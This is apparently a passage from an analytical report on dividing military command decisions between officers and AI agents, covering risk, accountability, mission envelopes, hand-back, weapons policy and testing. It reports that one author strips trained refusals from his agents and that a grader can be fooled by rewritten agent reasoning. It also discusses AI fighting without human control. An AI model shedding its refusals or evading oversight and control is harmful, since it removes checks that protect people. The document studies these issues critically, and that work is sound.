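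He also points out that an agent can take a subordinate's place only if it still works when the enemy cuts communications. A model in a distant data centre would be unreachable. His own agents use Qwen3.6, a Chinese model small enough to run on home computers, and he reports that its successor beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some long tasks. But an armed force that tests its plans with the largest model available and then sends a smaller one to the front will not have tested the model it is using.

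### Risk

Under mission command, superiors accept some risk so that subordinates can act, and subordinates take risks to achieve the commander's purpose. Whether an AI agent can do this depends mostly on what it is risking. If it loses a thousand drones searching for the enemy's guns, the loss is equipment, and the commander can decide beforehand how much to risk. If it sends an infantry company across a ford for the same reason, it needs some way to weigh soldiers' lives against the value of what they might find. The commander can set a limit, such as a number of casualties, but the right limit depends on what is at stake, and in a new situation this may change by the hour.

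An agent is not afraid, so its attention may not narrow under stress as a person's does. But it also shares none of the danger, and the manual lists shared danger among the reasons soldiers trust their leaders. A company that loses a platoon because of an agent's decision may be slower to act on the agent's next one. Nichols would start by using agents for intelligence and cyber operations, in small units led by people, and would not yet use them for lethal force.

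### Responsibility

A commander remains responsible for what subordinates do, but human subordinates bear some of the responsibility themselves. Nichols observes that a commander can remove a failed AI agent from the mission, but the agent has no career to end and no guilty mind for a court to judge. The officer who fielded the agent therefore also bears the share of responsibility that a human subordinate would have borne.

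This keeps the line of responsibility clear, but it may not be fair or useful. Agents can create further agents and give them tasks that no person wrote, so the commander may have to answer for orders that nobody in the headquarters has seen. Blaming the officer who approved the Patriot launch against the British Tornado would not have given him a way to check the software. Nichols wants units to record which model they used, what orders people gave, what the agents told one another to do and when a person intervened. Such a record could be more complete than what investigators usually get from people after a battle, and it would help establish what happened. But a commander would still need to know enough about the agent beforehand to make a real choice about using it.

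Accountability also affects what a subordinate does before he acts. A captain who knows he will have to explain himself has a reason to ask about an order that seems odd, or refuse a plainly illegal one. A model has no such reason, but developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, which can serve a similar purpose. Nichols removes these refusals from his own agents because they interfere with the mission. For military use, he proposes that engineers remove refusals, train the models on the laws of war and have officials certify the result. Whether this makes a better subordinate depends on how well the new training works, compared with the old refusals, in cases that neither set of developers foresaw.

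### Can an AI think of a new explanation?

The obstacles described so far are practical, and better models and better records might reduce them. In 2023, the scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argued that there is also an obstacle in principle. Their argument depends on a distinction between three kinds of inference.

Deduction applies a rule. If the ford is two metres deep and the trucks can manage only one, they can't cross there. Induction generalises from past cases. If a battalion has withdrawn after nine of its last ten radio silences, it will probably withdraw after the next one. Abduction is inference to the best explanation of the facts. If trucks are leaving the far bank but there are tank engines under the trees, a trap would explain both. The fire officers who built a story to make sense of an unclear fire were using abduction.

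Hunter and Bowen argue that command decisions in war require abduction, while machine learning relies on induction. In their view, induction cannot replace abduction, so more data or computing power will not make AI fit for command. If they are right, an AI will be least useful in new situations, where past cases are a poor guide and somebody has to think of an explanation that those cases do not provide.

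Models do learn from past examples, but learning by induction doesn't limit them to making inductions. People also learn from experience, and they can think of new explanations. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are strong evidence that models can too. To win one, a player has to notice something unexpected, guess at a rule that would explain it and test the guess. Current models can do this, so machine learning can support abduction, the forming of such explanations, at least in games.

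The right explanation is harder to find in war than in a game. A player who guesses wrong loses a few moves, but a commander may be able to test only one explanation before acting on it, and the enemy may have arranged the facts to suggest the wrong one. Models also did badly at inferring unstated points in the mission-analysis tests. So although Hunter and Bowen's argument fails, part of their conclusion may still be right if it is limited to what models have been shown to do in war, rather than what machine learning can ever do.

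Pfaff takes nearly the opposite view, that AI is especially valuable to a commander when it helps with abduction. In his example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They direct the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either idea. The model also searches earlier reports for similar cases without being asked, and revises its analysis as evidence comes in.

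In this example, people think of the two explanations, which is the most creative part. The model detects that something needs explaining and helps test the ideas, so the example gives less support than it might to Pfaff's statement that machines can generate candidate explanations themselves. Current models can certainly suggest some. An aid that listed several reasons why an airliner might turn and flee could have helped the Israeli general who, in 1973, could not think of an innocent one. But a list can also mislead, because a commander who sees six plausible explanations may assume there are no others.

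Pfaff and the two sceptics disagree more about logic than about who should command. He proposes judging people and software together by how well they fit the operational environment, and he leaves judgment, risk and the choice of action to commanders. Even if he is right about abduction, his argument supports using AI to help a subordinate understand a new situation, but does not show that AI could replace the subordinate.

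### Does AI make human initiative more important?

Older arguments for keeping people in these roles were made with simpler software in mind. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) starts from the "orient" step in John Boyd's model of decision making, in which people interpret what they observe through their culture, their experience and the way events are unfolding. Johnson argues that AI lacks this background and so cannot reliably complement people, let alone replace them, in understanding the strategic environment.

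The claim about complementing people now looks too strong. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, the best software produced far more workable plans than people did, although the problems involved battle management, not strategy. Language models also learn from vast amounts of writing about history, culture and politics, which gives them some of the background that image classifiers lack. However, they don't learn the background of a particular brigade this way, and their knowledge stops at the end of training unless somebody supplies the rest. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a similar case for *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to take in a whole situation quickly. Commanders need to practise this skill, which is a good reason to keep giving captains decisions to make, but it does not show that software can't make those decisions.

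Johnson's other main claim, that the spread of AI makes human initiative more important, has held up better. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated technology. Perrow argued that the people closest to the trouble need freedom to respond when many parts interact unpredictably, but that somebody at the centre needs enough control to stop a failure from spreading when each event quickly sets off the next. He doubted that an organisation could provide both that freedom and that control at once. A network of fast-acting agents spread across a battlefield would need both, and an officer who can see that something is wrong and stop the agents nearby may be the only remedy that works in time.

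AI may also tempt generals to take decisions away from the officers best placed to make them. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* explains that mission command relies on detailed information flowing up and short statements of intent flowing down. A general who can watch every platoon on a screen may feel that stating intent is no longer enough. The Defence Horizon Journal's *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* therefore recommends that senior commanders reconsider how they distribute authority. Nichols writes that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts. An AI that replaced a captain for this reason would be used for its obedience, and the army would lose the independent judgment that Moltke wanted from people on the spot.

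### Intent as the last human order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects people to lose most of these roles anyway. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will fight the opening battles of future wars without human control, because the fighting will move too fast for anyone to follow, and that a country that insists on keeping people involved will lose. People would still decide whether to start a war. They would also write the commander's intent, which AI agents would apply in battle at every level. Lacey thinks this document would run to tens of thousands of pages.

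The Army wants its statement of intent to fit in a paragraph. An intent of 20,000 pages sounds like the detailed planning that Moltke rejected, and Lacey himself writes that it may become the same thing as the war plan. The length could still be useful, though. A paragraph is enough for a captain because years of training and service supply the rest, but an agent might need that background in writing. Unlike a captain, an agent can also remember 20,000 pages.

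People would have trouble checking such a document. At 100 pages a day, an officer would need 200 days to read 20,000 pages, and would still have to notice that an instruction on page 300 might conflict with one on page 15,000. Lacey wants teams of people and AI to write it together, using thousands of simulations to explore what might happen. This would cover many more situations than a staff could think of alone. But the document would still omit any situation that the staff hadn't thought of and the simulations hadn't produced. The agents would then have to rely on the general purpose, as Shattuck's company commanders did.

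Lacey also expects the agents to pursue the commander's intent without moral considerations unless officers write them in. This isn't quite true of current models, since Nichols had to remove refusals that developers had trained into his model. But the developers chose those refusals for ordinary users, and an armed force that removes them will have to specify what should replace them.

Lacey concedes that AI systems may misinterpret their instructions, and may "prove brittle and collapse" when they meet something outside their training. He wants a well-trained human force in reserve partly for this reason. This concession is awkward for his plan, because he would leave the opening battles entirely to AI, and those are when each side is likely to reveal weapons and methods that the other has never seen.

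His argument depends heavily on speed. If the first hours decide a war and people can't keep up with them, a country may have to choose between an agent that sometimes misreads its intent and an officer who responds too late. Countries already face something like this choice in missile defence. It is much less obvious that a brigade faces it when it has all night to decide where to cross a river.

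Lacey calls the commander's intent the first and last order that the commander gives the AI, and it would guide the AI's decisions for the rest of the war. Staffs would update the intent in peacetime as weapons and enemies changed. But governments also change what they want after the fighting starts. If ceasefire talks began on the second day, the AI agents would still be acting on what their commanders had wanted the day before.

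## Which ways of dividing decisions between commanders and AI suit new situations?

An army that uses AI in command can assign some decisions to people and others to the AI, and reassign them as conditions change. A simpler choice, useful to consider first, is whether people or the AI should make every decision of a given type.

### When delegating every decision pays

Suppose an AI chooses wrongly in 3% of familiar situations and 60% of new ones, while people choose wrongly in 10% and 40%. These figures are only illustrative. If *n* is the share of situations that are new, the overall error rates are

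AI: 3% × (1 − *n*) + 60% × *n* = 3% + 57% × *n*

People: 10% × (1 − *n*) + 40% × *n* = 10% + 30% × *n*

The two rates are equal when *n* is 7/27, or about 26%. If all errors are equally serious, the army does better by delegating when new situations make up less than that share. People also take longer to decide, and a right decision can come too late. If delay worsens their rate by another 5 percentage points, the break-even share rises to 12/27, or about 44%.

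An army can estimate the 3% and the 10% from exercises. The 40% is harder to estimate, although historians have recorded how officers fared in many surprises over the centuries. The answer depends heavily on the 60%, which nobody knows, because measuring it would require a fair sample of surprises that the enemy has not yet sprung.

| AI's error rate in new situations | Delegation wins while new situations are under | The same, if delay costs people 5 points |
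|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 41% | 71% |
| 60% | 26% | 44% |
| 75% | 17% | 29% |
| 90% | 12% | 21% |

A contractor and a sceptic could agree on every exercise result and still reach opposite conclusions, because they assume different figures for the AI's performance in situations that neither has tested.

Errors rarely do equal harm. A mistake in a new situation may lose a company, rather than delay a convoy as it might in a familiar one. If errors in new situations are three times as harmful, the break-even share falls from 26% to about 10%.

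An army could make fewer errors by dividing decisions between people and AI than by giving them all to one or the other. If one situation in ten is new, the AI alone errs in 8.7% of cases and people alone in 13%. If the AI handled every familiar situation and people handled every new one, the error rate would be 6.7%. Nobody can sort situations perfectly, so a good arrangement has to give somebody a chance to notice that a situation is new and enough time to act on it.

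### A supply road at night

Suppose the brigade has crossed the river, and one of its battalions, farther ahead, will run out of fuel at dawn. Thirty fuel trucks must leave by two in the morning to reach it in time. For weeks the enemy has attacked with small drones. The brigade's jammers have brought most of them down, and drones on the ground have always been harmless.

At seven in the evening, about forty drones deliberately land along the main supply road. They will lie on the verges with their motors off and attack when trucks pass. At nine, enemy jamming cuts the brigade's link to its division, and the brigade's links to its own battalions become intermittent.

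Nobody in the brigade has seen this tactic, and the brigade's software was trained on records in which a drone on the ground was out of action. All the readings it receives are familiar, but they now mean something different.

### Approving what the AI recommends

In the most common arrangement, which is also the fastest, the software interprets the reports, ranks the options and recommends one, and a person approves or rejects it. Just after nine, the software recommends sending the trucks at ten by the main road. The commander checks the operating picture, but the same software produced it, so it also shows a clear road. The commander approves within a minute or two, and the trucks drive into the ambush.

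The Air Force's DASH experiments are good evidence that this arrangement works on well-specified problems. But the experiments with airline pilots and West Point cadets give less reason to trust it when the person approving has nothing independent to check the advice against. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting, which could catch many errors in familiar situations. On the supply road, however, several rounds of review would only delay approval unless a reviewer checked a source other than the screen.

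### Planning first, with the AI as critic

Alternatively, the staff can interpret the situation and draft a plan before anyone sees the AI's answer. The AI then lists what the plan overlooks and which assumptions it depends on, and the staff respond to each point. The AI may object to the plan but does not replace it.

Using the AI as a critic changes where it enters the planning process. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the U.S. Army's seven-step procedure. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, plays them out against the enemy's likely responses and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders. The staff sets the facts and assumptions during the mission analysis, and the researchers list the rigidity of those assumptions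 among the procedure's weaknesses. An AI that helps only with the comparison relies on whatever the staff assumed three steps earlier, whereas a critic can question those assumptions.

The flight-planning experiments give this arrangement some indirect support. Pilots who drew their own routes were more inclined to doubt the forecast, but they sometimes missed things, such as headwinds, that a critic could have pointed out. In 1999, Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested a critic with laboratory technologists who were identifying antibodies in blood. Those who used it made far fewer mistakes than those who didn't. The evidence on who should give an opinion first is mixed, though. In one recent trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

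An intelligence officer who maps the forty drones along the supply road might notice that nearly all of them lie within a few metres of the tarmac, whereas jammed drones should be scattered across the fields. She doesn't know what the pattern means, but she proposes waiting. The AI objects that several hundred grounded drones have done no harm and that the battalion needs its fuel. Both points are true, and the danger is that they will persuade her. An AI critic trained on earlier conditions will often object most to the person who has noticed that they have changed.

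Planning a single convoy this way might take 40 minutes, but the Army's full procedure for planning an operation can take days or weeks.

### Explanations before plans

The AI can also help commanders interpret what is happening, which is where new situations most often mislead people. Before anyone discusses a plan, the AI offers several explanations. For each one, it states what else should be true if the explanation is correct and what would rule it out. The commander then decides what to check.

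For the supply road, the list might have three entries:

- The jammers brought the drones down. Most should be damaged and widely scattered.
- Their batteries failed in the cold. They should lie anywhere along the flight path.
- They landed deliberately. They should be upright, close to the road and facing it.

A patrol with a night-vision scope can tell these apart in half an hour, and the software produces the list in seconds, so the trucks can still leave by ten.

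Klein's group expected this kind of aid to help more than aid that supplies options, but nobody seems to have compared the two in a military situation whose meaning had changed. The arrangement also depends on the AI listing what a commander still needs to find out, the task the models did worst at in the mission-analysis tests.

If this approach fails, it will probably be because the list omits the true explanation. A commander given three explanations may stop looking for a fourth, and a tired commander may pick whichever one lets the trucks leave on time. Adding "none of these" to the list is easy, but it helps only if someone is responsible for considering it seriously. The enemy can also plant misleading evidence, for example by scattering a few broken drones where a patrol will find them first.

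### A mission envelope with hand-back

A mission envelope is the set of conditions under which testers have tried a system and commanders may rely on it. An AI agent makes decisions without human approval while those conditions hold, and returns the decision to a person when one of them fails.

The brigade's envelope for its convoy agent might cover night moves on surveyed roads, against listed types of drone, with a working link to division. None of these conditions concerns drones on the ground, so the ambush doesn't trigger a hand-back. A detector that looks for unusual inputs would probably miss it too. But the link to division fails at nine, and the agent hands the convoy back. The link condition is useful even though it doesn't detect the ambush, because an enemy who springs a new tactic often attacks communications as well. Crude conditions that a machine can check with certainty,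 such as a lost link or an unlisted weapon, may be more useful than a sophisticated estimate of how new the situation is.

CSET recommends that commanders set something close to an envelope for decision aids, specifying the time, place and context in which a unit may use one. Their forces should be ready to change the software's settings as conditions and tolerance of risk change. CSET also recommends that operators train on the aid's limits, that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units recertify regularly. Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, modelled on the officers who run safety programmes, to record the software's flaws and its users' mistakes.

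This advice is sensible, but CSET offers it as a way to reduce risk, not as a tested method. It also requires people whom the Pentagon may not have. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026. An envelope is of little use unless someone checks that the system is still inside it, but officials from three of the ten AI projects the auditors asked about did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

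The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) defines reliability and robustness, two qualities expected of military AI. Reliability is performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended conditions. A commander whose agent has a well-tested envelope knows a good deal about its reliability but very little about its robustness, and so needs a plan for when a situation falls outside the envelope.

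#### Does hand-back reach the person least ready for it?

That plan usually relies on a person, which critics have long seen as a problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts that can't be automated, while taking away the practice that would have prepared people to do them.

Air France Flight 447 is the best-known example. In June 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting outside the cockpit, so the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never worked out what was wrong. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people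 on board.

A brigade commander who gets control of the convoy back at nine may be in a similar position. The agent has been running convoys for weeks. The commander doesn't know why it chose the main road, which trucks have been loaded or what the drones did at seven. The same jamming has also caused five other problems that the commander has to deal with.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose one situation in ten is new, and the detector from the earlier example catches 80% of new situations, with 5% false alarms. If the person who takes over errs in 40% of new situations, the overall error rate is 7.4%, compared with 8.7% for the AI alone. Hand-back stops reducing errors if that person errs in more than about 56% of new situations. It can therefore still help when the commander is somewhat unprepared. But if being unprepared raises the commander's error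 rate by 20 points, to 60%, it is better to leave the decision with the AI, even though the AI is wrong in more than half of new situations.

The objection is strong if the agent hands back the decision with nothing more than an alarm, but weaker if the army prepares for the hand-back. A commander who plans one convoy in five by hand stays in practice and knows the roads. The agent can also stop at a safe point before it hands over, such as by holding the trucks in the depot, whereas Flight 447 could not stop in mid-air. The decision also need not go to the commander, since somebody else is much better placed to make it on this road.

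### The officer beside the road

A lieutenant commands the checkpoint halfway along the supply road. She can see a drone on the verge through her night sight, upright and undamaged, with its camera facing the road. If the commander has already authorised her to close the road, she can do so in less than a minute, without any link to brigade.

The Israeli tank crews of 1973 are the best evidence for this arrangement, since within days they worked out how to survive a new missile threat, well before their headquarters did. But Shattuck's company commanders matched their superior's intent in only a third to a half of cases, so the lieutenant may easily misjudge what her commander wants. If she knows only that trucks must not drive into danger, she will close the road for the night and the battalion will run out of fuel. If she also knows that the fuel must arrive by dawn, she has a reason to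 look for a farm track. She also can't see the rest of the battlefield, and with the links failing, the officer on the next road won't learn what she has discovered unless somebody drives there to pass it on.

Software can support a commander without taking the decision away from her. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas who wanted to see what was in front of them. It grew one application at a time as units asked for more. Russia, according to CSIS, has effectively shelved a top-down command system it had worked on for twenty years in favour of similar front-line tools. This is evidence that soldiers will use software built around their needs, but it doesn't show whether they make better decisions with it.

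The arrangement adds almost no delay if the lieutenant has her authority beforehand. If she has to ask for it, she could lose the whole night, because the enemy has cut the links she would use.

### Acting alone when contact is lost

An army can instead authorise the AI in advance to carry on when nobody can reach it. This is attractive for drones because, as CSIS points out, most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator and become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it.

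Weapons already do limited versions of this. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators chose the final groups of targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and prioritise targets with their own cameras. If the link failed, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target the operator had already selected. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator at all. CSIS says nobody has fielded complete autonomy of this kind and that Russia has come closest, but the same paper also says Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

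An army can learn little about command judgment from these cases, because the machine is finishing a narrow task that a person chose or a designer defined. Even a narrow task can become outdated while the machine is in flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible if it attacked something else.

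On the supply road, the convoy agent sends ten trucks at ten o'clock, and the ambush destroys them. The links are down, so the agent receives no report and nobody can tell it to stop. If it treats the absence of bad news as success, it will send ten more trucks at eleven. This arrangement adds no delay, but it can repeat a mistake faster than any other.

A narrower permission would prevent the second loss. When contact fails, the agent could finish moves already under way, defend the force and hold everything else, but start nothing new. The battalion still needs fuel while the agent holds, so a commander who expects to lose contact should decide beforehand how long the agent may wait and who takes over the trucks when that time is up.

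### Does the slower side lose anyway?

The Pentagon's leaders worry more about delay. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR. He was talking about how fast the Pentagon adopts AI, but people often make the same argument about decisions in battle. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. If the enemy's AI decides in seconds, a careful human may lose despite making the right decision.

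Delegating to AI is right for some decisions. Once the roadside drones take off, the trucks' defences have a few seconds to fire, which is too little time to wait for a person. The army should let AI decide whether to fire, and accept the errors that come with it.

The argument fails when people extend it from firing a shot to choosing a route. In the illustrative figures, an AI that errs in 60% of new situations does better than a person who errs in 40% only if delay raises the person's failure rate by more than 20 percentage points. At the depot, the trucks don't have to leave for five hours, so the brigade has no use for the hour a commander would save by approving the first recommendation at nine. Asking for explanations and sending a patrol would take about 35 minutes and lose almost no opportunities.

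Commanders can also save time by giving software the parts of a decision that carry little risk. It can calculate fuel loads, find farm tracks wide enough for a truck and draft three sets of orders while the patrol is out. That leaves people more time to work out what the drones are doing.

Nobody has tried all six arrangements on the same new situation, so any ranking is a matter of judgment. For this brigade, the best choice is probably a combination. As soon as the drones come down, the staff asks for explanations and sends a patrol. The lieutenant has authority to close the road and knows when the fuel must arrive. The agent holds the trucks if contact fails, and the guns fire automatically. Simple approval looks like the worst choice on a night like this, although it would have been the best on most earlier nights.

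### Choices with no agreed right answer

Calculating error rates assumes that one answer is right, but many command decisions have no single right answer. If the only open track is dangerous too, the commander has to weigh the drivers' lives against the risk to a battalion without fuel, and two good officers could disagree. CSIAC's *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts* introduces a research programme called In the Moment with the same kind of example, in which two seasoned leaders make different tactical decisions in the same scenario.

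DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment as a three-and-a-half-year programme to study whether people would trust algorithms to make decisions, starting with medical triage, in which a medic with too few supplies decides whom to treat first. Researchers measure the priorities that guide a person's choices, set an AI to follow them, and compare it with a baseline AI. DARPA planned to start with small units and move on to mass-casualty events. According to the contractor Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025, added cybersecurity and aims at delegation with the "human off the loop", meaning that nobody supervises individual decisions.

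The results so far come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They studied 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and measured how much weight each person gave to four considerations: whether the patient is to blame for the situation, whether the patient belongs to the same unit, the medic's own safety, and the need to search for more casualties instead of treating those already found. When participants had to delegate to either an AI aligned with their own priorities or a baseline AI, they chose the aligned one in 85% of cases.

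That preference is clear, but people had to pick one of the two AIs, so it doesn't show how many would rather have kept the decision. Alignment was also only weakly correlated with how much they said they trusted each AI (about 0.22), accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. McVay and colleagues measured willingness to delegate rather than patient outcomes, and that may be unavoidable when nobody agrees on the right answer.

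The most useful finding for new situations came from a separate virtual-reality test in which participants moved freely among the casualties. Their measured priorities predicted the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This suggests that a person's priorities carry over to less structured settings, so an agent that has lost contact might reasonably apply a commander's known attitude to risk. But decisions also depend on beliefs about the situation, so an agent that shared the brigade commander's values exactly would still send the trucks down the main road if it believed the drones were dead.

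### The American rule on human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. Under the first version, issued in 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact with its operators was not allowed to choose targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

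The rule does not require a person to approve every shot, and "appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security notes that American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack and a brigade planning a convoy need different rules. But the vagueness leaves a commander to decide what is appropriate in a new situation, when that is hardest to judge.

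The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that this leaves out decision aids, which rank the targets a person then approves. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these aids and to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI helps choose a target. CSIS would redefine an autonomous weapon to include software that directs other weapons. The fuel convoy would probably remain outside the rules under either proposal, because the brigade isn't using the AI to attack anything.

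American policy may have changed since the 2023 directive. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Any change may have little immediate effect on the most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use these models in autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

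Congress may also put the rule into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would require that people be able to supervise the systems, intervene or shut them down, and take manual control if the systems fail. The military would have to record how each system selected its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

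These requirements resemble an envelope with hand-back and share its weakness, because a manual control helps only if somebody realises in time that they need to use it. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

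## How can an armed force test a division of decisions before relying on it?

The Senate's draft would have the Pentagon test AI against enemies who adapt. This is difficult because a test can include only situations somebody has thought of, and armed forces most need to know about situations nobody has anticipated. The Heritage Foundation's *Joint Force Experimentation for Great-Power Competition* quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, on the Naval War College's pre-war games. He said they had covered so much that nothing in the war with Japan came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". In fact, the range of Japan's torpedoes had also surprised his fleet.

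An armed force can still test how a team copes with surprise, because a situation has to be new only to the people and software taking part. On the supply road described earlier, the controllers of an exercise could secretly decide that drones on the ground now attack. They would then record when somebody first notices something odd, when the news reaches a person who can change the plan, when the plan changes, when fuel is moving again, and how many trucks are lost in the meantime. A pass mark alone would not distinguish between two staffs that both got the fuel through by dawn, one after losing six trucks and the other after closing the road on a lieutenant's warning.

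On other nights the drones should really be dead. Otherwise a staff that stopped every convoy would score very well, even though its battalions would run out of fuel in a war.

Nobody who built the software or trained the staff should help write the surprises. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme enforced the same separation. Each surprise works only once, because participants talk to one another, so an army needs many small ones. The army must also assume that a team that copes with ten invented surprises will cope better with a real one. This is plausible, since noticing and reporting a surprise are much the same task each time, but there is little direct evidence for it.

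### What a passed test supports

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. It divides the case for fielding a system into a claim about what the system will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. It concludes that the argument is the weak part for AI agents, because all eight assumptions behind established tests hold less well for them.

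| What established tests assume | How an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent invents actions as it works |
| Testers can list the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | The agent may gain tools and helpers after certification |
| Repeated runs vary around a stable pattern | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
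| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory changes how it behaves |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events change |
| Tested parts behave the same way once combined | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| A person can supervise the system | The person has less time and understands less |

In one example, an agent proposes two changes to a force. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would class both as reassigning a unit, and might check only the harmless one.

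Agents that work well individually can also fail when they work together. One may plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, each correctly but with different assumptions about where the force will be. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone.

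Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents and tests work, and ran no experiments. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of them. The review gives good reasons to question a contractor's test results, but it doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe.

They find that current methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". Narrower claims may be supportable if the methods behind them mature. One is that the agent works within a mission envelope, a defined set of operating conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already define theirs by weather, type of road and speed. In a military envelope, though, an enemy can change most of the conditions.

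Another narrow claim is that the agent can't break certain limits, because separate software checks each action before it takes effect. A rule against trucks entering closed roads is precise enough to test thoroughly, unlike an instruction to avoid needless risk. But a rule barring trucks from roads with active drones won't stop a convoy if the software has wrongly recorded the drones as dead.

Testers can also measure how much an agent varies when it repeats a task with the same model, tools and starting memory. Suppose it sends trucks into an ambush in 5% of runs. A tester who runs the task 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. The chance of seeing none in 60 runs is less than 5%, so 60 clean runs would be better evidence that the agent is reliable, but only in the one situation tested.

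Checking the agent's steps as well as its answer can reveal a good result that it reached by luck or by an unsafe route. Other AI models can do some of this checking, but they are easy to mislead. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised a grader's false positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such graders to find runs for people to examine, not to certify a system.

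The review does not cover how well a person can supervise an agent, which Richard and colleagues call the largest gap. Testing a division of decisions depends on this, so an army also needs measures and experiments that include people.

### Scoring the commander, staff and software together

Pfaff proposes measuring the whole team in three ways. Representational fit is how well the team's picture of the battlefield matches the real one, with a useful level of detail and visible uncertainties. Inferential fit is how plausible, consistent and useful the team's explanations are. Adaptive fit is how well the team's decisions improve as results come in.

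These are the right things to measure, but most of them don't yet have a procedure that two testers could follow and get the same score. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of real anomalies that the system catches:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

This score is easy to calculate, but it depends on how many of the decisions are new. The detector in the earlier example scores 38% if 20 decisions in 1,000 are new, and 80% if 200 are. A contractor could double the score by putting more new decisions in the test, so testers should report hits and false alarms separately.

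To judge plausibility, Pfaff would have people list competing explanations and score how well each fits the evidence. At the river, "the enemy is withdrawing" would have scored very well. If the scorers share the team's mistake, a high score shows only that they agree. In an exercise, the controllers know the truth, so they can check whether the highest-scoring explanations were correct. Several people should also score separately so that testers can see how much their scores differ.

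Whether an explanation is good enough to act on depends on how much risk the commander will accept. Pfaff acknowledges this may be subjective, but commanders could at least write down their threshold before they see the options. He also recommends rescoring the team after every round. Because an exercise reveals how each decision turns out, this would show how quickly the team recovers from a wrong explanation.

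### A trial with officers and AI agents

An army could adapt Shattuck's exercise on commander's intent to find out whether an AI agent can stand in for a company commander. The trial would work like this:

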